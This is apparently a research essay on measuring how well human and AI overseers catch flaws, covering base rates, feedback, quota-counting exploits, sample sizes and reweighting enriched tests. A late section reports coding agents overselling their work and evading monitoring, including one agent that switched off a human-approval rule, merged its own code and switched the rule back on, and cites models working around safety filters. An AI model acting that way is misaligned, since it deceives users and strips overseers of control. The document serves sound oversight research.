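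Overseers who get feedback learn a high base rate much faster than a low one. Five flaws in the first ten tasks are about 165 times as likely at a base rate of 50% as at 10%, so the overseer soon has a rough estimate of the rate. But twenty clean tasks in a row are only about seven times as likely at 1% as at 10%.

### Statements against experience

A stated rate alone can affect judgement. Street and Richardson, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told raters that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to watch would be truthful. The raters indicated their judgement moment by moment, and the stated rate influenced them early in each statement.

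Experience may be harder to override. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, had 48 students remove explosive gas cylinders from a simulated burning building that contained 25 cylinders. During training, half the students met an average of two explosive cylinders per building and the other half met six. Before the test, the experimenters truthfully told the students whether to expect far fewer, about as many or a lot more. Among students tested with two, those who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, despite the accurate warning. Training made no difference among students tested with six.

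The experiment only loosely resembles oversight. Every building contained at least one hazard, so the rate was the number of hazards per building, not the share of flawed tasks. Each group had only 12 students, and the test covered six buildings without feedback, so the students had little chance to unlearn the old rate. Still, many evaluations have the same structure. If an experimenter trains overseers on a practice set full of flaws and then tells them that flaws will be rare, the results may partly reflect the practice set.

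People can learn two rates at once. In *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015), 16 people searched for a letter T in displays that alternated between a 95% and a 5% chance of containing one. The overall rate was 50%, but people were less likely to report a target on the 5% displays, even when they had looked straight at it. So if most of the flaws in a test are in the legal questions, overseers may learn one rate for law and another for everything else.

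The effect on recognising a target was about twice as large, in log-odds, when the T had a different colour in the two kinds of display, which made the rare T unfamiliar as well. A test with many similar flaws therefore raises the overseer's estimate of the base rate and also gives the overseer practice at recognising that kind of flaw.

### Feedback after each verdict

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between a base rate of 40% to 60% and one of 1% to 30%. At the lower rate, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was larger by 0.97 (interval 0.08 to 1.86) in studies that gave feedback after every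 trial than in studies without feedback.

The proposed explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that the person was right to answer "absent", so they learn to expect no target. Feedback summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from a single publication, which is too little evidence to establish that delayed feedback is harmless.

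The figure of 0.97 is uncertain. It comes from comparing studies that differed in other ways too, and its interval nearly reaches zero. Caruso and colleagues ran 24 such regressions and found two significant results, when about one would be expected by chance. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had usable data, and less precise studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, because experiments that switched feedback on and off found the same direction. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards, face matching and blood cells in which rarity made people stricter only when they received feedback.

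Withholding feedback can also push people in the opposite direction. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widen their idea of a category as its members become rarer, and flag things they would previously have passed. Levari and colleagues discovered this in 2018 and called it *prevalence-induced concept change*. In an oversight test, a reviewer who had seen no serious errors for an hour might begin to count awkward phrasing as a serious error. In visual search, the evidence for this effect is weak, and removing feedback mostly just removes the strictness.

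Feedback probably matters largely because it conveys the rate. Epping and colleagues reanalysed data from students who classified white blood cells as cancerous or not, with no feedback in the main part of the experiment. The students' misses still rose as cancerous cells became rarer. Before each block, the experimenters had told them the share of cancerous cells, which may be why they needed no feedback to become less willing to call a cell cancerous.

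### What balanced feedback did on a labelling platform

In the field experiment by Epping and colleagues, described earlier, 290 participants judged images of cells. A third of the images were feedback images, which had known answers, and the rest needed labels. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels and either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

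When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, individuals missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback lowered misses and raised false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images to be labeled were the same in both conditions, so the feedback caused the change.

It is less clear that a false belief caused the change. Prizes of up to $30 depended only on the feedback images, so a participant who understood this would want a criterion suited to a 50% rate, whatever the rate among the other images. The balanced group also did see 30% cancerous cells overall, counting the feedback images. Either a changed belief or a changed incentive would make people flag more.

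Using several labellers per image does not reliably solve the problem of misses. In the student data, individuals missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. Suppose each labeller independently misses a given flaw with the same probability:

| Each labeller misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
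| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

Voting amplifies whatever most people do. In the field experiment, most individuals caught the cancerous cells, so pooling nine yes-or-no answers per image reduced misses to 28%.

Recalibration worked better, provided that Epping and colleagues applied it to the crowd. The method takes a stated probability, converts it to log-odds and adjusts it with two constants:

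new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The images with known answers determine a and b. With a = 1 and b = 1.5, for example, a stated probability of 36% becomes 72%.

When the researchers recalibrated each person separately, individual misses in the 20% feedback group rose to about 60%. This happened because, when only a fifth of cells are cancerous, a well-calibrated probability for a doubtful cell is often below 50%, so the procedure counts the cell as healthy. The average of nine such estimates was too cautious. In one example, about 75% of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Recalibrating the average as well cut misses to about 9%, with 3% false alarms.

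This second step moves the line between "cancerous" and "healthy" without changing which images the crowd finds most suspicious. It therefore corrects the criterion but doesn't change discriminability. It also needs images with known answers, which are the expensive part of any labelling operation.

Training can pass the same bias on to an AI overseer. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on the crowd's labels. In the 20% feedback condition, the yes-or-no labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. The classifiers picked up most of the labellers' reluctance to flag without ever being given a base rate.

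### Did the programmers learn the task or the rate?

*Looks Fine to Me*, the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, gave 36 programmers six tasks in two rounds of three. Each round had one correct solution, one visible failure and one silent defect. After the first round, the researchers showed the programmers how their three solutions had done. The programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%).

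One explanation is that participants learned the rate. One who had failed a task despite feeling confident said the failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and led to more thorough checking. Someone who reasons this way has learned about the experiment, and the extra care may not last through a month of ordinary work in which the agent's code is nearly always fine.

The other explanation is that participants learned the task. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of the silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but the share of their checks that tested a relevant requirement rose from 50% to 63%. When a check produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it 11 times out of 15 in the first round and 19 out of 20 in the second. This improvement looks like skill, although a suspicious person is also more likely to take an odd output for a bug.

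The design cannot separate these explanations. Every participant saw their results, so no group had only the practice. Both rounds had the same mix of solutions, and each participant saw the three kinds in the same order in both, so an alert participant could have guessed where the next silent defect would be. Dissanayake and colleagues rotated the two sets of tasks between rounds, so an easier second set is an unlikely explanation, but they acknowledge that learning and task position may have contributed.

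False alarms would help distinguish the explanations, because a programmer who had only become more suspicious would start rewriting correct code, while one who had become more skilled would not. The published results do not report false alarms by round. A follow-up could show the first-round results to only half the participants and give some people in each half a second round with no defects.

Another result suggests that suspicion can be brief. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct solution came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. Someone tracking a long-run rate would hardly change their estimate after one correct solution, so this looks more like momentary alertness. However, only six people were in the group with a correct solution in between, and across all tasks, participants caught silent defects about equally often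 before and after a visible failure.

### Counting down a fixed quota

Experimenters often fix the number of flaws in advance. Suppose exactly 10 of 20 tasks are flawed, and the overseer knows this and gets feedback after each verdict. If four of the first six tasks were flawed, six flawed and eight clean ones remain. The overseer can accept the next task without reading it and be right 57% of the time. The best guess is always whichever kind has more tasks left.

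Statisticians know this as a card-guessing problem. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, trace it to clinical trials, where a doctor who knows that half the patients will get each treatment can count the treatments already given and guess the next one. The doctor could then, perhaps unconsciously, steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. For m tasks of each kind, a formula by Blackwell and Hodges gives the expected number of correct guesses:

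m + ½√(πm) − ½

Here π is the circle constant, not the base rate. With m = 10, the result is about 12.3 out of 20. An overseer who read nothing would score a d′ of about 0.6 in such a session, three times what Bond and DePaulo's figures imply for people trying to detect lies.

Kuba and Panholzer (2023), in *On Card Guessing with Two Types of Cards*, work out the full distribution, including for unequal numbers. The counter's score can never fall below the size of the larger group. Beyond that, the counter gains only from lucky guesses at moments when equal numbers of both kinds remain. Applied to a session of 20 tasks, the theory gives:

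| Flawed tasks | Correct verdicts from always guessing the commoner kind | Correct verdicts from counting | Verdicts the counter knows for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 18 | 18.1 | 6.1 |

When flaws are rare, counting them barely improves accuracy but does more damage to the test. Once the second of two flaws appears, the overseer knows the remaining tasks are clean and can stop reading. On average, about six of the 20 tasks remain at that point, and correctly accepting them provides no evidence about the overseer's false-alarm rate.

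Withholding feedback stops a pure guesser from learning the base rate, but an overseer with some skill can still estimate it by counting their own confident verdicts. *Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) describes this trick for multiple-choice exams. Test makers often balance the answer key, so that each position (A, B, C and so on) is correct about equally often. A candidate can answer the questions they know, find the position they have used least, and choose it for all the rest. In simulations of the SAT, the American college admission test, this added 10 to 16 points to a candidate's verbal score.

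An overseer can do the same. If the overseer knows that 10 of 20 tasks are flawed and is sure about 16 of them, nine of which are flawed, the other four must contain one flaw. Accepting all four then gets three right. This strategy works best in short sessions. In the SAT simulations, candidates who knew 90% of the answers guessed the rest correctly 38% of the time in short sections and 31% in long ones.

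### Exploits that need no counting

Some tests include a flawed and a clean version of the same task, as Chen and colleagues' restaurant recommendations do. An overseer who sees both versions knows that exactly one is flawed and only has to pick the more suspicious one. In the standard model, an unbiased overseer with a d′ of 1.5 judges 77% of single tasks correctly but picks the flawed version of a pair 86% of the time. The real advantage is probably larger, because comparing the two texts also shows where the flaw must be. An AI overseer that judges every task in a fresh session can't compare them. With human overseers, the experimenter can give each version to a different person, but this requires more people and makes it harder to separate differences between versions from differences between reviewers.

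If flaws are common, the overseer can flag everything. At a base rate of 67%, as in the coding study, this would give 67% accuracy, perfect recall and an F1 of 0.80. An experimenter who looked only at recall would mistake this for perfect performance. If flaws are rare, the overseer can get high accuracy by accepting everything, as the deferring overseers described earlier did. The overseer doesn't need to know the exact rate to choose between these strategies, and can usually tell from feedback on the first ten tasks which one scores better.

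### What the remedies cost

The experimenter can plant a flaw in each task independently with probability π. An overseer who knows π then learns nothing from earlier tasks about whether later ones contain planted flaws, and has no quota to count down. Bar-Hillel and Attali point out that a test maker can announce this policy openly, whereas balancing depends on secrecy. Israel's national testing institute switched to random answer keys in 1999 as a result of their work.

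Random draws make the number of flaws vary between sessions. With 20 tasks per session and a base rate of 10%, about 12% of sessions would have no flaws. A simple compromise is to fix the total number of flaws for the whole study and assign tasks to overseers at random. With 50 overseers and 1,000 tasks, the study can have exactly 100 flaws while the number in each session still varies. Random draws don't hide the base rate itself, so flagging or accepting everything works as well as before.

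**An undisclosed rate that varies between sessions** makes it harder for overseers to settle on a blanket strategy in advance. Clinical trials use a related precaution. Some trials use blocking, which sets fixed quotas for each treatment within small groups of patients. SPIRIT, a guideline for trial protocols, advises researchers to keep the details of any blocking from the staff who enrol patients. It quotes a protocol that uses blocks of random, undisclosed sizes.

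Hiding the base rate from overseers has drawbacks. They will still form a belief about it, but the experimenter won't know what that belief is and so can't judge whether their criterion was sensible. Asking them to estimate the rate at the end of each session helps a little. Expectations may also carry over from one session to the next, as they did in the burning building, so the order of each person's sessions matters. And if real overseers know roughly how reliable the AI is, hiding the rate makes the test less like their work.

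**Withholding feedback** makes overseers learn the base rate more slowly and stops pure guessers from counting how often flaws appear. It also stops overseers from learning the task, so the test may underestimate people who would improve with practice, and overseers may drift towards flagging harmless things. Caruso and colleagues advise matching the feedback to the setting the experiment is meant to represent. Many real reviewers rarely find out what they missed, so a test without feedback is more realistic for them.

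**Sessions without flaws.** If some sessions contain no flaws, overseers can't reason that there must be a flaw somewhere, and one who flags everything in such a session produces only false alarms. But these sessions can't measure recall, and they take time. At 20 minutes per task, the pace in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, 20 clean tasks take a reviewer nearly seven hours. Announcing that some sessions are clean also changes behaviour. Tai and colleagues cite earlier research in which people told to expect "0, 1, or 2 targets" searched for less time than people told "1 or 2 targets", and had fewer hits and fewer false alarms.

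**Scoring with stated penalties.** The experimenter can set penalties so that overseers lose more by accepting or flagging everything than by reviewing. With equal penalties and a base rate of 10%, an overseer with a d′ of 1.5 gains little by reviewing instead of accepting everything, as shown earlier. If a miss loses nine points and a false alarm loses one, the same overseer loses 90 points per 100 tasks by either accepting or flagging everything, but about 41 by reviewing with the best threshold.

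This works because the penalty ratio equals the odds against a flaw. With the same penalties at a base rate of 50%, flagging everything would lose 50 points and the best reviewing would lose about 44, so overseers would again have little reason to read the work. The right ratio for the test may also differ from the ratio of the real stakes, and an overseer who understands the scheme can work out the base rate from the test's ratio.

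Penalties do not remove guessing either. *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali, 2004) argues that exams which deduct points for wrong answers still have a guessing problem, and that the deductions create new problems. Crediting a flag only if the overseer also identifies the flaw guards more directly against flagging everything, but someone then has to judge whether each explanation is right.

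## How many flawed and how many clean tasks does a precise result need?

In a test of N tasks at a test rate of π, only the Nπ flawed tasks count towards recall, so its standard error is

√(r(1 − r) / (Nπ))

The false-alarm rate depends on the clean tasks in the same way, and its standard error is √(f(1 − f) / (N(1 − π))). In large samples, 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, a distance known as the 95% margin. Take an overseer with 70% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate who reviews 200 tasks:

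| Test rate | Flawed tasks | Margin on recall | Clean tasks | Margin on false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9 points | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 10% | 20 | 20 points | 180 | 3.2 points |
| 5% | 10 | 28 points | 190 | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 2 | Too few to estimate | 198 | 3.0 points |

Lowering the share of flawed tasks in a test from 50% to 5% triples the margin of error on recall and narrows the margin on the false-alarm rate by only about a quarter.

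### The price in review hours

A reviewer must check about K/π tasks to see K flawed ones, where π is the share of test tasks that are flawed. At 15 minutes per task, seeing 30 flawed tasks takes 15 hours if π is 50% and 750 hours if it is 1%. With 30 flawed tasks, a measured recall of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points either way. Narrowing that to 5 points takes 323 flawed tasks, or about 160 hours of review at 50% and 8,000 hours at 1%.

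Medical researchers, who call recall "sensitivity", plan studies of about this size. *Accuracy of Vitalograph lung monitor as a screening test for COPD* reports a target of 248 patients with chronic lung disease and 248 without, so that a true sensitivity of 85% would give an interval wholly above 80%. Reviewing 496 tasks at 15 minutes each would take 124 hours.

AI overseers review much faster than people, so the main work in evaluating them is making the tasks and confirming that each planted flaw is a real flaw.

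### The best split depends on the goal

Janes and Pepe (2006) noted in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy* that medical researchers, too, commonly recruit as many healthy people as patients, though nobody had determined the right ratio. An even split can be best for testing whether a marker is associated with a disease, but judging how well the marker classifies people requires a different calculation. They worked out the best ratio for estimating the ROC curve and the area under it. For an overseer who gives yes-or-no verdicts, the calculation is short.

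Suppose the goal is to estimate r − f or, equivalently, balanced accuracy. The variance of the estimate is

r(1 − r)/(Nπ) + f(1 − f)/(N(1 − π))

Turning a clean task into a flawed one shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel, which happens at

π = √(r(1 − r)) / [√(r(1 − r)) + √(f(1 − f))]

For the overseer above, the two square roots are 0.458 and 0.218, so 68% of the tasks should be flawed. The flawed share is larger because the overseer's verdicts on flawed tasks are harder to predict.

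Now suppose the goal is precision in real use, at a known deployment rate. Taking logarithms of the earlier odds formula gives

log odds of precision = log odds of a flaw + log r − log f

The deployment rate adds only a constant, so it has no effect on the best split. The variance of the estimated log r is roughly (1 − r)/(rNπ), and log f follows the same pattern, which leads to

π = √((1 − r)/r) / [√((1 − r)/r) + √((1 − f)/f)]

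For the same overseer this is 13%. Precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false alarm rate, r/f, so it is sensitive to relative errors in each, and these are large for rare events. A hundred clean tasks produce about five false alarms on average, but could easily produce three by chance. That would lower the estimate of f from 5% to 3% and raise the estimated odds that a flag is correct by two-thirds, whereas a two-point error in recall would change them by only 3%. The relative standard error of a small rate is about one over the square root of the number of events, or 45% for five false alarms. Reducing it to 20% takes 25 false alarms, which requires about 500 clean tasks.

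The fewer false alarms overseers raise, the more the best share of flawed tasks differs between the two goals. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is 82% for estimating r − f and 6% for estimating precision.

Someone worried about missed flaws will also want to know the share of accepted work that is flawed. Its odds are the deployment odds multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − f), and the same method gives 87% as the best share of flawed tasks in the test. The best shares for precision and for accepted work always add up to 100%, so an even split is a fair compromise. The next table shows how many tasks each goal requires at different test rates, as a multiple of the number required at its best split.

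| Test rate | r − f | Precision | Flaws in accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 2.5 | 76 |
| 13% | 3.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 68% | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 87% | 1.3 | 5.8 | 1.0 |

The curves are flat near their lowest points, so a rough guess at r and f is good enough for planning. A test rate of 1% is inefficient even for estimating precision, the goal that calls for the largest share of clean tasks. These results assume that recall and the false-alarm rate do not change with the test rate.

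A small test gives an imprecise result even with the best split. At a deployment rate of 1%, this overseer's precision is 12%. A typical 95% interval from 200 tasks would run from about 6% to 25% if half the tasks were flawed, and from about 7% to 22% if 13% were flawed.

Flawed tasks usually take more work, since someone has to devise and check each flaw. If a flawed task takes k times as much work as a clean one, the experimenter should divide the ratio of flawed to clean tasks by √k. If a review takes 15 minutes and planting a flaw takes another 45, k is 4, and the best share of flawed tasks falls from 68% to 51% for r − f and from 13% to 7% for precision. If ten overseers review every task, planting is a small part of the total work, and the best share for r − f rises back to 65%.

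When the number of flaws is fixed, for example because the experimenter has only a small collection of natural errors, adding clean tasks can still help. With 30 flaws, using four clean tasks per flaw instead of one nearly halves the standard error of the log odds of precision but reduces the standard error of r − f by only 7%. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* uses this kind of design, keeping all 289 patients who had a blood clot and matching each with one to four people who did not.

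### Intervals for small counts

The margins above use a normal approximation that fails when counts are small. If an overseer catches 30 flaws out of 30, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if recall were certainly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested intervals based on this approximation on simulated results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also did badly. For 30 catches out of 30, it too gives a standard error of zero, because every resample contains 30 catches.

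The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the recall at which the overseer would have only a 2.5% chance of catching at least as many flaws as it did, and its upper end is the recall at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of catching that many or fewer. Bowyer and colleagues consider this interval too wide in practice. They prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that pulls the estimate towards 50%.

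| Flaws caught | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% | 35% to 93% |
| 21 of 30 | 54% to 86% | 52% to 83% | 51% to 85% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% | 60% to 78% | 60% to 79% |

By the *rule of three*, an overseer who catches all n flaws has a miss rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 therefore only shows that the miss rate is below about 10%, since an overseer with a miss rate of 9.5% would still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% requires catching all of 299 flaws. At 15 minutes a task, that takes about 150 hours of review at a test rate of 50% and 7,500 hours at a test rate of 1%.

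The splits derived above for precision need similar care because they are also large-sample results. Steinberg (2006), in *Sample Size for Positive and Negative Predictive Value in Diagnostic Research*, describes related methods developed with Fine and Chappell and suggests checking them by simulation when samples are small. The software that Schaarschmidt (2025) documents in *Inference and Design for Predictive Values in Diagnostic Tests* gives a warning if a plan has fewer than five expected hits, misses, false alarms or correct acceptances.

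The same software offers a Bayesian interval for small tests. It draws a plausible recall given the hits and misses and a plausible false-alarm rate given the verdicts on clean tasks, then computes precision at the deployment rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the deployment rate is an estimate from another sample, the software can draw that too, which widens the interval.

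### Repeated judgments are not new tasks

An AI overseer can judge the same task a thousand times for little money, but those judgments show only how it handles that task. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments on 19 tasks. Each overseer judged each correct recommendation three times in every condition, which gives 57 judgments per condition. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never changed its verdict between runs, so its 57 judgments carry about as much information as 19. Its false-alarm rate with the most elaborate account was 37%, with a margin of error of about 22 points. Treating the 57 judgments as independent would understate that margin as 13 points.

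Chen and colleagues allowed for this by treating the task as the unit of analysis. They found that labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm to about a third. The interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.67 times the original odds, even though the result was based on more than 2,200 judgments of correct recommendations.

Repeating tasks helps when verdicts vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Repetition shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

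Different tasks can also overlap. Suppose the tasks come in groups of m, such as variants of one bug or errors in one document. The *intraclass correlation* (ρ) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The variance then grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on school maths problems generated from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, compared with 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent problems. Planting ten versions of each of ten bugs may reduce the effective sample size in the same way.

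The correlation is sometimes much lower. For coding tasks from the same software repository, Qiu found a typical value of about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave a result about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would. A test drawn from very few sources can't be used to estimate its own correlation. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, intervals based on resampling repositories never contained the true score, while intervals that used a correlation from earlier results contained it about 95% of the time.

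When there are more groups, the experimenter can resample whole groups. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and computed intervals by resampling whole papers. For most of the capable reviewers, the margins were between 5 and 9 points, close to the 7 or so expected if the errors were independent. This is probably because nearly every paper received the same mix of errors, so no paper had a harder set by design. But each field had only 15 papers, and resampling so few groups tends to understate the uncertainty.

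Judgments by the same human overseer are also correlated, because some people flag more readily than others. If ten people judge ten flaws each and the correlation within a person is 0.2, their 100 judgments give about as much precision as 36 independent ones. Recruiting more people would then help more than giving each person more tasks.

### Comparing two overseers on the same tasks

If two overseers review the same tasks, a hard task tends to hurt both, and much of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out. Suppose A catches 70 of 100 flaws and B catches 60:

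| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A catches** | 55 | 15 |
| **A misses** | 5 | 25 |

If the two results are treated as separate samples, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of 13 points, so it could be due to chance. A paired comparison reduces the margin to 8.5 points. Only the 20 flaws on which the overseers disagree help show which is better, and A caught 15 of them. If the overseers were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the one to catch a disputed flaw, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of *McNemar's test*.

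Pairing also reduces the number of flaws a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 150 flaws if both overseers see the same ones, and about 350 for each overseer if they see different ones. The experimenter should run the same comparison on the clean tasks, in case A just flags more tasks, flawed or not.

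The test can also show when a small difference is weak evidence. In the comparison by Felicia and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini raised six false alarms and o4-mini raised one. If o4-mini's false alarm was on a run that GPT-4.1-mini also flagged, the disagreements split five to nil. A split at least that uneven has a 6% probability if the two models have equal false-alarm rates. If o4-mini's false alarm was on a different run, the split is six to one and the probability is 13%. Neither result meets the usual 5% standard.

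When tasks are grouped, comparisons between reviewers need to be paired by group. Zubeldia and colleagues did this by repeatedly resampling papers and scoring both reviewers on the same resampled set. On astrophysics papers, their own system, Skepthical, caught 71% of the errors and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61%. The two systems' confidence intervals overlap, but the paired comparison found a significant difference. With a shorter version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 69%, and the remaining gap was not significant. The first comparison had correctly ruled out luck in the choice of papers, but much of the gap came from the wording of the prompt.

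## Can a test with many flaws stand in for a setting with few?

A test enriched with flaws can predict performance in real use if the designer knows roughly how rare flaws are in real use, and if the overseer, the flaws and the clean work are much the same in both settings. But the real rate of flaws can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and human overseers often behave differently when flaws are rare.

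### How often real work goes wrong

Ordinary mistakes, severe misbehaviour and deliberate sabotage occur at very different rates. Ordinary mistakes alone range from common to very rare. GPT-4 got a quarter of Recchia's specialist questions wrong, while Lijo's drafting model made no errors in 140 briefs.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often coding agents misbehaved in 8,600 real sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. An AI judge looked for *overselling*, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, where it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second AI model argued against every severe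 verdict before it became final.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Any monitor evasion | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The SWE-chat rate of monitor evasion differs by a factor of eight depending on whether the definition covers all cases or only severe ones. An agent that skipped the automatic checks on a commit to a side branch counted as evading monitoring, but not severely. One severe case was an agent that switched off the rule requiring human approval, merged its own code and switched the rule back on.

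The rate depends even more on the setting. Finding no severe evasion in 3,671 sessions suggests a true rate below about 0.08%, more than 20 times lower than in SWE-chat. One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe cases, almost half, and leaving out those cases would lower the rate to about 1.1%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions had explicit review rules that the agents could break. A company that requires review of every change may see more evasion than one that requires none, because its agents have a check to evade.

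Rates also differ between models. Overselling occurred in 62% of sessions with Haiku 4.5 and 17% of those with Opus 4.7, both older models. But each figure comes from fewer than 50 sessions, and people used different models for different tasks, so Transluce warns against comparing the figures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during internal use. Anthropic gives the same upper limit for Opus 5. These figures aren't directly comparable with Transluce's 1.9% because the units differ. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If each completion in a 200-completion session had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 2% of such sessions would contain at least one. Workarounds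 probably cluster in a few sessions, which would make the share lower.

Nobody has a comparable figure for deliberate sabotage. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no overtly malicious actions, long-term deception or deliberate underperformance. But monitoring is most likely to miss competent sabotage, and Anthropic reports in the same document that the model is among the best it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

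The number of incidents found also depends on which transcripts people search. Anthropic found three incidents when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. For sabotage, a designer therefore has to assume a scenario to set the deployment rate, and should try several.

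### Reweighting an enriched test

Reweighting makes each test task count for more or less, so that the flawed and clean shares match real use. The weights are:

flawed tasks: π_use / π_test

clean tasks: (1 − π_use) / (1 − π_test)

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 flawed and 100 clean tasks, and 2% of tasks in real use are flawed. Each flawed task gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each clean task a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.

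| Outcome | Count in the test | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 0.04 | 3.2 |
| Misses | 20 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 5 | 1.96 | 9.8 |
| Correct acceptances | 95 | 1.96 | 186.2 |

Precision is 94% (80/85) in the test but 25% (3.2/13) after reweighting. The precision formula gives the same answer, but weights also work for any average over tasks. For example, if the overseer spends 12 minutes on each flawed task and 8 on each clean one, the average is 10 minutes in the test and just over 8 in real use.

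A cruder method is to discard flawed tasks until the remaining sample has the deployment rate, but this wastes data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that read an agent's action log and judge whether someone has hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email it reads. Their main test set has 831 attacked runs and 825 clean ones. Reaching a 2% attack rate by discarding would leave only about 17 attacked runs. An earlier version of the study did discard attacked runs, and the interval for one detector at 2% was 2.46 times wider than with reweighting. Narrowing an interval that much normally takes about six times as much data.

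Reweighting is valid only if the overseer behaves the same at both rates, the planted flaws resemble real ones, and the clean tasks resemble real clean work.

### Does the overseer behave the same at both rates?

A test with many flaws can stand in for a setting with few if the overseer is a fixed detector, because it judges each run separately. The same is true of an AI overseer that judges each task in a fresh session with an unchanged prompt. It is not true if the prompt states the error rate, as Lijo's experiment showed, or if the overseer is a person who adapts to how often flaws turn up.

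The mammogram experiment that Wolfe describes is an unusually clean test of this assumption. The radiologists read identical images in the enriched set and in routine screening, so any failure of reweighting must come from the readers or their circumstances. Reweighting the results from the enriched set would have underestimated the misses in routine screening by more than half and slightly overestimated the false alarms.

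Such comparisons are rare because, as Wolfe points out, a radiologist may read thousands of cases in a year but can't read that many in an afternoon. This comparison also required safeguards and the radiologists' consent.

If rarity changes only the criterion, discriminability (d′) measured in an enriched test still applies in real use, even though recall and the false-alarm rate do not. Evidence on whether rarity changes only the criterion is mixed. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, review earlier experiments and find that d′ stayed about the same in one simulated baggage search but seemed to fall with rarity for mammograms, cervical smears and trained baggage screeners. It is safest to treat d′ from an enriched test as an upper limit on what human overseers will achieve in real use.

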